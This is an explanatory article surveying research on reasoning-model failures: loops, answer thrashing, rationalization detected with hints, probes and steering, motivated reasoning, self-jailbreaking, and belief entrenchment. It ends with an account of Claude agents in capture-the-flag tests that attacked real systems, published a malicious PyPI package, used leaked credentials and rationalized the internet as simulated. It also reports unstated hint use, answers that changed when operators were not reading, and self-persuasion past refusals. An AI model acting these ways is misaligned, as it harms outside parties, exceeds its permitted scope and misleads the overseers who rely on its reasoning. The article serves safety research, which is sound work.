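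OpenThinker3 1.5B did something similar when it had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It ran into a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake several more times. In the graph, the researchers prevented this by training on walks that slightly favored untried paths. The resulting model never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Distillation data in which the teacher tries something new after a failure might do the same for real models, but the researchers did not test that.

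A loop also gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. In two looping chains from OpenThinker3 1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token climbed toward 1 as they repeated. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the original graph task by replacing one training walk in a thousand with a pure loop, which raised the average number of returns from the hub to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 at a temperature of 0.2. A temperature high enough to prevent most loops may therefore be too low to end a long one.

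### LoopBench

AIME problems were not designed to cause loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a benchmark for that purpose. LoopBench has 700 problems of two kinds. Some ask for hundreds of digits of a root or a quotient, and others require long chains of dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. The instructions forbid the model to skip a step. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The open models in this table ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the last two at their default settings:

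| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B base model | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in all kinds of models, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Loop rates depend on the task. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 6.7% of the 2025 AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, so their low rates are weak evidence about current models.

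Some of the benchmark's problems are flawed. The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no answer needs more than 500 digits, yet a sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop if the model writes one digit per token. A sample path-planning problem has no solution. Each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one and the sum has to go from 0 to 36, but every point with a sum of 3 is an obstacle. The paper prints only one sample per task, so it is unclear how common such cases are. Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers, and some of the statement loops may come from models that should have reported that the task was impossible.

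### From circling to repetition

Duan and colleagues also examined what happens before the text starts to repeat. They represented each sentence in a looping chain by the average of the model's final-layer activations, then grouped similar sentences into 200 clusters. In statement loops, the sequence of clusters began to repeat well before the wording did. The model was still writing new sentences, but they kept falling into the same few clusters, many of which consisted of doubts and fresh starts such as "maybe I misread the problem".

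To explain why the repetition then continues, the researchers looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As is normal, most of the weight went to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which gives a V-shaped curve. But once the recent text consists of repetition, the model draws mostly on that repetition, which makes another repeat more likely. The researchers saw attention to the repeated text increase during loops. They did not change the attention to see whether a loop would end, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

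Because the circling comes first, a developer might catch a statement loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate looping from normal text. It gives sentence i a score x_i, and a running total adds up the scores:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in normal chains. If r is 0.5 and four sentences score 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the total goes 0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.8. The alarm goes off only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so a single odd sentence doesn't trigger it.

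Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, usually about 40 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal chains. About half of the test chains were loops, and a larger share of the alarms would be false where loops are rarer. For R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the method caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal chains. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 6% of this model's responses contained statement loops. At those rates, 1,000 such responses would produce about 44 correct alarms and 226 false ones.

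When an alarm went off, the researchers inserted an instruction to conclude and answer. For the same model, 88% of looping chains then finished within 4,000 tokens, compared with 80% when the instruction came only after sentences had begun to repeat. They did not measure whether the answers were right. Given the false alarms, the instruction would also interrupt many sound chains.

### Where the two accounts differ

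Both papers find that models tend to loop when they are stuck, that repetition reinforces itself, and that randomness helps but does not solve the problem. They differ on whether looping is related to model size and distillation. Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between looping and either factor, and conclude that loops come from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

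Their own figures suggest that statement loops become rarer as models grow. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, but numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total barely changed. Statement loops also became rarer with size among the distilled Qwen models. Pipis and colleagues' explanation concerns hard reasoning steps and does not obviously apply to long rows of digits. Randomness also affects the two kinds of loop differently. From the least to the most random setting, statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen 7B fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, while numerical loops fell only from 30.6% to 14.9%. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%.

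Duan and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek-R1 had fewer statement loops than the ordinary Qwen3-8B (6.3% compared with 10.4%). Distillation therefore doesn't have to cause looping, and how well a model is distilled probably matters more than whether it is distilled.

The two explanations are otherwise compatible. Errors in learning can explain why a model starts to loop, and attention to recent text can explain why it keeps looping. However, they suggest different remedies. A detector can stop a loop, but only better training could teach the model the step it was missing.

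### Questions that cannot be answered

A model can also continue after it has recognized the problem. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school math problems. They counted a response as abstaining if the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. On the altered problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 1,226 on the intact ones, and abstained in 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain of thought first, averaged 202 tokens on the altered problems and abstained in 46.9% of cases.

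DeepSeek-R1 raised the possibility that the problem was unsolvable in 95.5% of its chains, on average at about the second step. On formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", it raised this possibility every time but abstained in only 6% of cases. It did better when the mismatch was obvious, as when a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils. It abstained in 84.3% of those cases, though it took about 2,000 tokens to do so.

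Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning put too little pressure on length. A more direct explanation is that nearly every training problem has an answer, so an outcome reward favors trying over abstaining. The failure isn't inevitable in reasoning models, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7% of the math problems, more than any of the models without long reasoning. But fine-tuning on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas was enough to make a small Qwen model without long reasoning write longer responses and abstain less.

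These models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on 2026 models. The best recent evidence is a case in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was asked to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. It quickly identified the problem as underspecified but tried anyway, and continued after saying it was giving up. It then set the free variables to zero, which made the statement trivial, reworked that approach 56 times and confidently presented a wrong proof. One transcript cannot show how often this happens, but it closely matches the 2025 pattern, in which models recognized the flaw early but didn't stop.

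The same system card describes a run in which a command-line tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around this, including sending data through network ports and DNS queries, before it apologized for being unable to answer. Many of the attempts differed from earlier ones, so a detector of repeated text could easily miss such a run. An agent can also fail to stop after it has succeeded. An earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process.

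### Answer thrashing

In a much rarer kind of loop, the model labels a value as wrong but keeps writing it. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and found it in training transcripts of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The model's text makes clear which word or number it is about to write, but it then writes a different one. It points out the error, tries again and repeats it, often with expressions of frustration. It usually recovers and gives the correct output, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list.

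Anthropic first attributed this thrashing to training problems with incorrect answer labels. If training has rewarded a wrong answer often enough, the model may produce it from memory even after working out the right one. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same explanation of its own case in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven*. But Mythos Preview also thrashed on variable names in code, where no answer label is involved. Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing. Each failed attempt also adds another copy of the wrong value to the text. As in other loops, this may make the next failure more likely, but Anthropic did not test that.

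The behavior affected roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less than for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic does not expect it at any appreciable rate in ordinary use. It matters mainly because the model detects its error but does not correct it, so training it to notice mistakes would not help.

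## Reasoning toward a conclusion already chosen

A chain of thought can be free of loops and obvious errors and still argue for an answer that the reasoning didn't produce. Reading it is rarely enough to tell, because an argument that defends an answer can look just like one that led to it. Researchers therefore test for rationalization by asking the model a question, changing something that shouldn't affect the right answer, and asking again. If the model's answer changes as a result and its stated reasons don't mention the change, something other than those reasons helped determine the answer.

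The change can be in the prompt, such as a hint that names one of the options, or in the model, such as a tendency that earlier training rewarded. Hints are not always irrelevant. A statement in the prompt that an expert favors option B is some evidence for B, so a model that cites the expert as its reason for choosing B is not rationalizing. It would be rationalizing if it chose B because of the expert but gave a chemistry argument as its only reason.

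### Hints that move the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran this comparison on three open models: Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), algebra (AQuA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). For every question, they hinted at each of the options in turn. Some hints attributed the option to an expert, some put it into an earlier answer by the model itself, and some placed it in a metadata tag for the correct choice. Nearly all responses fell into three categories:

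| Category | Answer without a hint | Answer with a hint at B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Not B | B |
| Resistant | Not B | Same as without the hint |
| Aligned | B | B |

The hint in the model's own earlier answer caused the most switches and the metadata tag the fewest. Models kept their answers most often in algebra, where they can compare the hint with a calculated result, and switched most often on common-sense questions. Gemma, the smallest model, switched more than the other two.

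Any added sentence could change a close decision, so some switches might be accidents. But accidental switches would be spread across all the other options, and switches to an option the hint had not named were uncommon. The label "motivated" describes only the switch, so it applies even if B is correct and regardless of whether or how the chain of thought mentions the hint.

How often models mention using a hint varies widely. In 2025, Anthropic tested hints that presented the answer as information the model had obtained improperly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints in 41% of the cases where they changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 19%. Across all hint types, chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

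*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a replication on eleven models, found that every model sometimes followed a simple hint without saying so, at rates that differed by a factor of about ten. When hints were complex and had to be worked out before use, models silently followed them little more often than they would have picked the same option without a hint. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points above that baseline. A model that needs written steps to decode a hint will usually leave those steps in its chain of thought (CoT), where a reader can find them.

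How often models appear to acknowledge hints also depends on which text the researchers read. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer shown to the user in only 28.6%. These figures come from a keyword search that counts any mention of the hint, including one that dismisses it. Even so, a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

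### What a probe can read before the reasoning starts

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on the models' internal activations, using only chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. One set of probes read the activations just before the first token of reasoning and predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option. Their AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and hint types.

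Separating motivated answers from aligned ones is harder, because both match the hint. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the finished chain. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

The early probes don't establish that the models had chosen their answers before they began to reason. A switch is possible only if the hint disagrees with the answer the model would otherwise give, and it is more likely if the model is unsure. A probe that detected this disagreement and uncertainty could predict many switches even if the model had not yet chosen its answer. Differences between questions could also inflate these probes' scores, as they did the scores that Bulut examined.

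A probe applied before the first token also can't distinguish between attempts at the same prompt, because their activations are identical at that point. If half of 100 sampled attempts ended in the hinted option, the probe couldn't predict which half. To conclude that the model had settled on its answer in advance, one would have to sample many chains per prompt and find that nearly all of them ended in the same answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin used greedy decoding, which gives one chain per prompt, so their experiment can't measure how often chains agree.

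A third set of probes tracked the hint itself. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe in one middle layer identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the chain. The probe's accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) midway and rose to 95% at the end. The hint seems to become important again as the model approaches its answer.

Probe results from late in the chain need particular care, because the probe may be detecting the word that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. It applied probes at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, in chains that went on to reach the right answer. A probe for the upcoming name was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance, while a probe for the final answer was correct 22.1%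 of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. In a second experiment, on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all changed between the experiments, so it is unclear why the results reversed.

This confound cannot fully explain the results of late probes for hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option at the end of the chain even when the model was about to give a different answer.

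### Changing the answer from inside

Another way to test whether an early signal matters is to alter it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks, each with two possible answers.

1. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference as a direction.
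2. They checked how well that direction predicted answers to new questions. The AUROC was above 0.9 in nearly every case on three tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where reasoning raised the models' average accuracy most, though only narrowly.
3. They added the direction to the model's activations while it reasoned, which researchers call steering, and counted how often the answer flipped.

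Steering along this direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering along an unrelated one. The text the models then wrote shows rationalization more directly than any other result in these experiments. Some models wrote a false premise that supported the new answer. One that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi now wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

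However, the researchers steered the models at every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the results show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model's state before the reasoning decided it alone. Changing the reasoning could also change the early answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model abandoned a correct answer more than half the time when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a version containing a misleading mistake. Steering a reasoning model rarely flipped its answer.

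*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A linear probe could decode the decision with high confidence before the model answered, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought instead of resisting it.

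Deciding on an answer early is not a fault in itself. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could detect the final answer long before the text revealed it. On hard graduate-level questions, the models' leanings changed as they reasoned. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes also registered a large shift, so the backtracking was seldom just for show. A model that knows the capital of France and then explains its answer has reasoned after the fact, but it hasn't rationalized, because rationalization also requires that the answer was chosen on an unreliable basis.

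### Unstated reasons and false reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not prove a chain of thought is misleading. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of chains that followed a hint did not mention it. But a chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave most of it out. Suppose a hint draws the model's attention to answer B, and the model then finds a sound argument for B, without which it would have chosen another answer. A chain that gives only the argument is incomplete but not false.

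Replacing a silent chain with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one of the small models. Those chains were therefore contributing to the answer.

They also sampled many chains that followed the same hint and asked how likely it was that at least one of them mentioned it. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% with 16 chains, and the other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the silence about the professor is incompleteness. The inference is weak, because a low rate of mention adds up quickly. If each chain independently mentions the hint 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

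1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and a user normally sees only one chain. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Checked against human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the first test on chains that contained no word of the hint and reached the same conclusion, but that does not rescue the sampling result.

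The third kind of evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the prompt, x_h the prompt with the hint, c and c_h the chains that the model writes for each, and p the probability it then gives to the hinted option. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 when the model gets the plain prompt and the chain it wrote for that prompt. If adding only the hint raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If instead swapping in only the chain written with the hint raises p to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in every small model and task, even though the chains never named the professor. So the hint influences the answer partly through the written argument.

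An indirect effect through the chain shows that the chain plays a part in the answer, but not that its argument is fair. A one-sided case for the hinted answer, with the inconvenient facts left out, would also make that answer more likely and produce an indirect effect. Silence about a hint therefore proves only that the account is incomplete. Calling it rationalization requires signs that the argument itself was distorted, such as the invented premises in Cox and colleagues' experiment. Another check is to hint at each option in turn and see whether the model accepts a fact when the hint favors one option but denies it when the hint favors another.

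### Habits that training rewarded

A chain of thought can also be biased while hiding nothing, so Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, separate motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain is unfaithful if it misreports how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is motivated if it works toward a desired outcome by stressing the points for it and playing down those against it, even if the chain records this accurately.

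Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to favor one kind of answer and then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. Four of the five tasks come from two sets of everyday choices, one between a safe and a risky option and the other between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

| Task | What training rewarded | What the later principles called for |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Weighing and avoiding harm |
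| Safe | The risky option | The safe option |
| Risky | The safe option | The risky option |
| Now | The later reward | The immediate reward |
| Later | The immediate reward | The later reward |

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and an algorithm trained it to imitate the highest-scoring ones and avoid the lowest-scoring ones. The score depended on the recommendation or on compliance, with a penalty for bad formatting. It did not reward any particular style of argument.

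As training went on, the models followed the principles less in all five tasks. Their reasoning also became more motivated, as rated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The models reinterpreted the principles rather than ignoring them. In one response, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward and discounted the larger one, saying "I may not even need it in a year". Such reasoning can also mislead a model that monitors it, especially a small one.

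The Safe and Risky tasks are the most informative pair. The models trained on them started from the same weights and faced the same kind of choices, but each learned to justify the option its training had rewarded. The merits of the options do not easily explain this difference.

It is less certain how steeply motivated reasoning rose. One of the researchers rated 50 responses by hand and came within one point of the judge on 46. But the judge also had access to the principles and could tell where the reasoning was heading, so its ratings may partly measure disobedience to the principles, which rose at the same time. The standard prompt also asked the model to say what it thought best before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first opinion. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. They did each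 training run only once, on one small model, with about 60 test prompts per task.

Every training example in this experiment rewarded the wrong behavior, and Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train on such data. It is not yet known what happens if only 5% of the rewards are misguided. But the mechanism requires only a habit that training has strengthened and a rule that the model is supposed to reason about, so it can occur without bad intentions.

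### Arguing past a refusal

Training on harmless data can also cause this failure. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that had gone through reasoning training on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of a set of clearly harmful requests, and afterward to between 60% and 95%. In roughly 20% to 60% of these cases, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained a passage in which the model talked itself into helping, even though nobody had tried to trick it.

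The models could still identify harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, and in more than 85% of the self-persuasion cases, the model identified the problem in its chain of thought before giving reasons to dismiss it. The persuading sentences also affected the model's activations, which moved toward compliance and away from treating the request as harmful. This shift disappeared when the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuses.

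As a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained one 7B model on its original 1,000 reasoning examples plus as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the safety tests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. But about 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt at self-persuasion, so the added data mostly taught the model not to act on its excuses.

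### Belief entrenchment and the Martingale Score

All of these tests require the experimenter to guess what might bias the model. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that works without a hint or an answer key. It relies on the principle that nobody who weighs evidence fairly can predict which way their own belief will move.

Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely and is waiting for a report. A favorable report would raise the estimate to 90%, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 40%. For 70% to be a consistent estimate now, the favorable report has to have a probability of 60%, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The expected change is then 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0. If the person could already foresee a rise, the estimate should have been higher to begin with. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale:

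E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0 for every p

Here b_prior is the starting belief and Δb is the later belief minus the starting one. The Martingale Score M is the slope of an ordinary least-squares line that predicts Δb from b_prior over many questions:

M = Σ(Δb_i − mean Δb)(b_prior,i − mean b_prior) / Σ(b_prior,i − mean b_prior)²

For example, a model might move from 0.7 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, and the starting beliefs lie 0.2 above and 0.2 below their mean of 0.5. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the slope M is 0.5. The model has moved further toward whichever side it started on, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Fair updating gives a slope of zero on average, and a negative slope means the model tends to retreat from its starting view.

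The beliefs are those a reader would infer from the text. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly that step supported the claim. Two human raters each rated about 20 problems, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.88 and 0.72.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. These are the scores for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning without a special system prompt:

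| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score except GPT-4o's in forecasting differed significantly from zero. Every model showed stronger entrenchment on contested opinions than in forecasting. DeepSeek R1, the only one of these models trained to reason at length, had the lowest scores on opinions and paper review, but one model is too few to draw conclusions about the effect of reasoning training.

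The numbers look small because they are for a single step of reasoning. If the slope were 0.05 at every step and beliefs moved away from 0.5, ten steps would multiply a belief's distance from 0.5 by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. A belief of 0.70 would become 0.83 without any new evidence.

Prompting helped little. The average score was 0.072 with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, 0.075 with no prompt, and 0.082 with a prompt to hold on to the starting view, and the margins of error overlap. When two copies of a model debated each other, no forecasting score differed significantly from zero, but several scores for paper review were higher than with ordinary reasoning.

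Across the three prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for ordinary reasoning were positive. The three negative scores came from paper review with the prompt to hold on to the starting view, which should have had the opposite effect. The published average for paper review, 0.086, matches the individual scores only if these three are counted as positive. If they are counted as negative, the average is 0.057. Paper review still ranks between forecasting, which averages 0.037, and opinions, which average 0.103.

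For forecasting, He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those around 0.04 did worse. The link between higher Martingale Scores and less accurate forecasts held after controlling for the model, the prompt and the style of reasoning. They found no such link for paper review. The forecasting result is a correlation between setups, which is not enough to support the paper's claim that it demonstrates causality.

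A positive slope can also appear when a model's belief has not changed, because models often begin with cautious phrases and commit themselves later. If a model leans strongly toward "yes" from the start but first writes "this seems plausible", the judge will record a rising belief. Random errors in the judge's ratings lower the slope, because a starting belief that is rated too high will tend to be followed by an apparent fall. Noise alone would therefore not produce the positive scores.

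More seriously, a model that never changes its mind has Δb = 0 on every question and therefore gets a perfect score of zero. The score can detect beliefs that grow stronger without cause, but not beliefs that stay the same despite evidence against them. It would also miss the effect of a hint that had already shaped the model's first belief.

That matters if it is used in training, as He and colleagues suggest. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on repeated answers rather than chains of thought. They asked a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning with a penalty on this drift reduced it substantially without lowering accuracy. Stability is desirable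 in this setting because the model receives no new evidence between answers. In a long chain of thought, the same penalty would also reward a model for ignoring a mistake it had just found, unless the reward also depended on getting the answer right.

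## Biased reasoning in long agent runs, and training against it

Hints and steering bring out rationalization in models' answers to short questions. In 2026, rationalization also appeared in agents that had worked for many hours and could affect real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have been isolated from the internet. It describes biased reasoning as the most worrying fault. The models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were already doing.

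Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve secret data from a fictional company's system. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. The incidents occurred in seven runs across four models, and each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

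In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their chains of thought and so seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. A model that writes "this is simulated" may be making an honest mistake, or it may have favored that conclusion because it allowed the task to continue.

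### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognized that its exercise was a simulation, but it kept believing this after it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. To solve the exercise, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of these companies to get into that company's live database.

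At action 81 of 1,881, the model noted in its chain of thought that PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet. One action later, it correctly wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested that conclusion systematically. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

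To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret such evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate instances of the model, without the context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in its chain of thought in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It had attributed the output to the simulation in 72% of cases and left the question open in 27%.

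The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The model in the run had also read that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to start out doubtful. Suppose it gave the real internet a probability of 1%, and then saw an output that a real system is four times as likely to produce as a simulated one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four:

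(1 / 99) × 4 ≈ 0.04

The probability is now about 4%, so it is still sensible to call the output simulated. An instance that starts at 50% would go to 80% on the same evidence. After five independent outputs of this strength, the odds rise from the original 1% to (1 / 99) × 4⁵ ≈ 10.3, a probability of 91%. The real outputs were not independent, because a very good replica of the internet would produce all of them, so the probability should have risen more slowly, but it should still have risen.

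What the model said went the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan (about action 70) | up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | around 60% |
| By action 250 | about 15% |
| Until the first compaction (about action 870) | 5% to 25% |
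| Until the second compaction (about action 1,690), including the publication of the package | near 0% |
| After the second compaction | about 40%, then around 30% |

The prompt was the same at every point, so its statement about internet access cannot explain the decline. But the model's own record of plans, actions and remarks about the simulation had grown. Compaction probably matters too. When an agent's context fills up, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary, which can state an earlier guess as an established fact.

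It is less clear that commitment to the plan caused the decline. Acknowledgment was highest just after the commitment and stayed fairly high for another hundred actions. No comparison run had the model spend as long on the internet without a harmful plan. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers immediately after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to settle the question.

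The model's answers also depended on who would read them. When a question came as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgment rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to claiming certainty, and in 7% it stopped or scaled down its actions. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it dismissed that number as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most, though it had received no new evidence.

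### Resampling an edited transcript

Answers to questions are still only text from the model. Another method, resampling, measures what the model does when part of its context changes.

1. The researchers cut the recorded transcript at a point of interest, such as action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan.
2. They edit what the model sees there. For example, they add certificate information that makes a server look genuine or fake.
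3. The model continues from the edited transcript many times, for one turn or several. In longer continuations, another Claude model writes the tool outputs, so nothing reaches the internet.
4. A language model grades whether each continuation contains the action in question, and the researchers compare the rate with that of the unedited transcript.

At action 67, signs of a genuine server raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But with or without these signs, the model acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of continuations. In one of them, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that it was looking at either the real PyPI or a very complete simulation.

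When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission. Its decision-making was at fault as well as its beliefs, since even a 10% chance of attacking strangers is a good reason to stop and ask. Anthropic calls the fault in decision-making recklessness.

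The researchers also inserted a user message that limited the task to the systems it named. How well this worked depended on how recently the message had come:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

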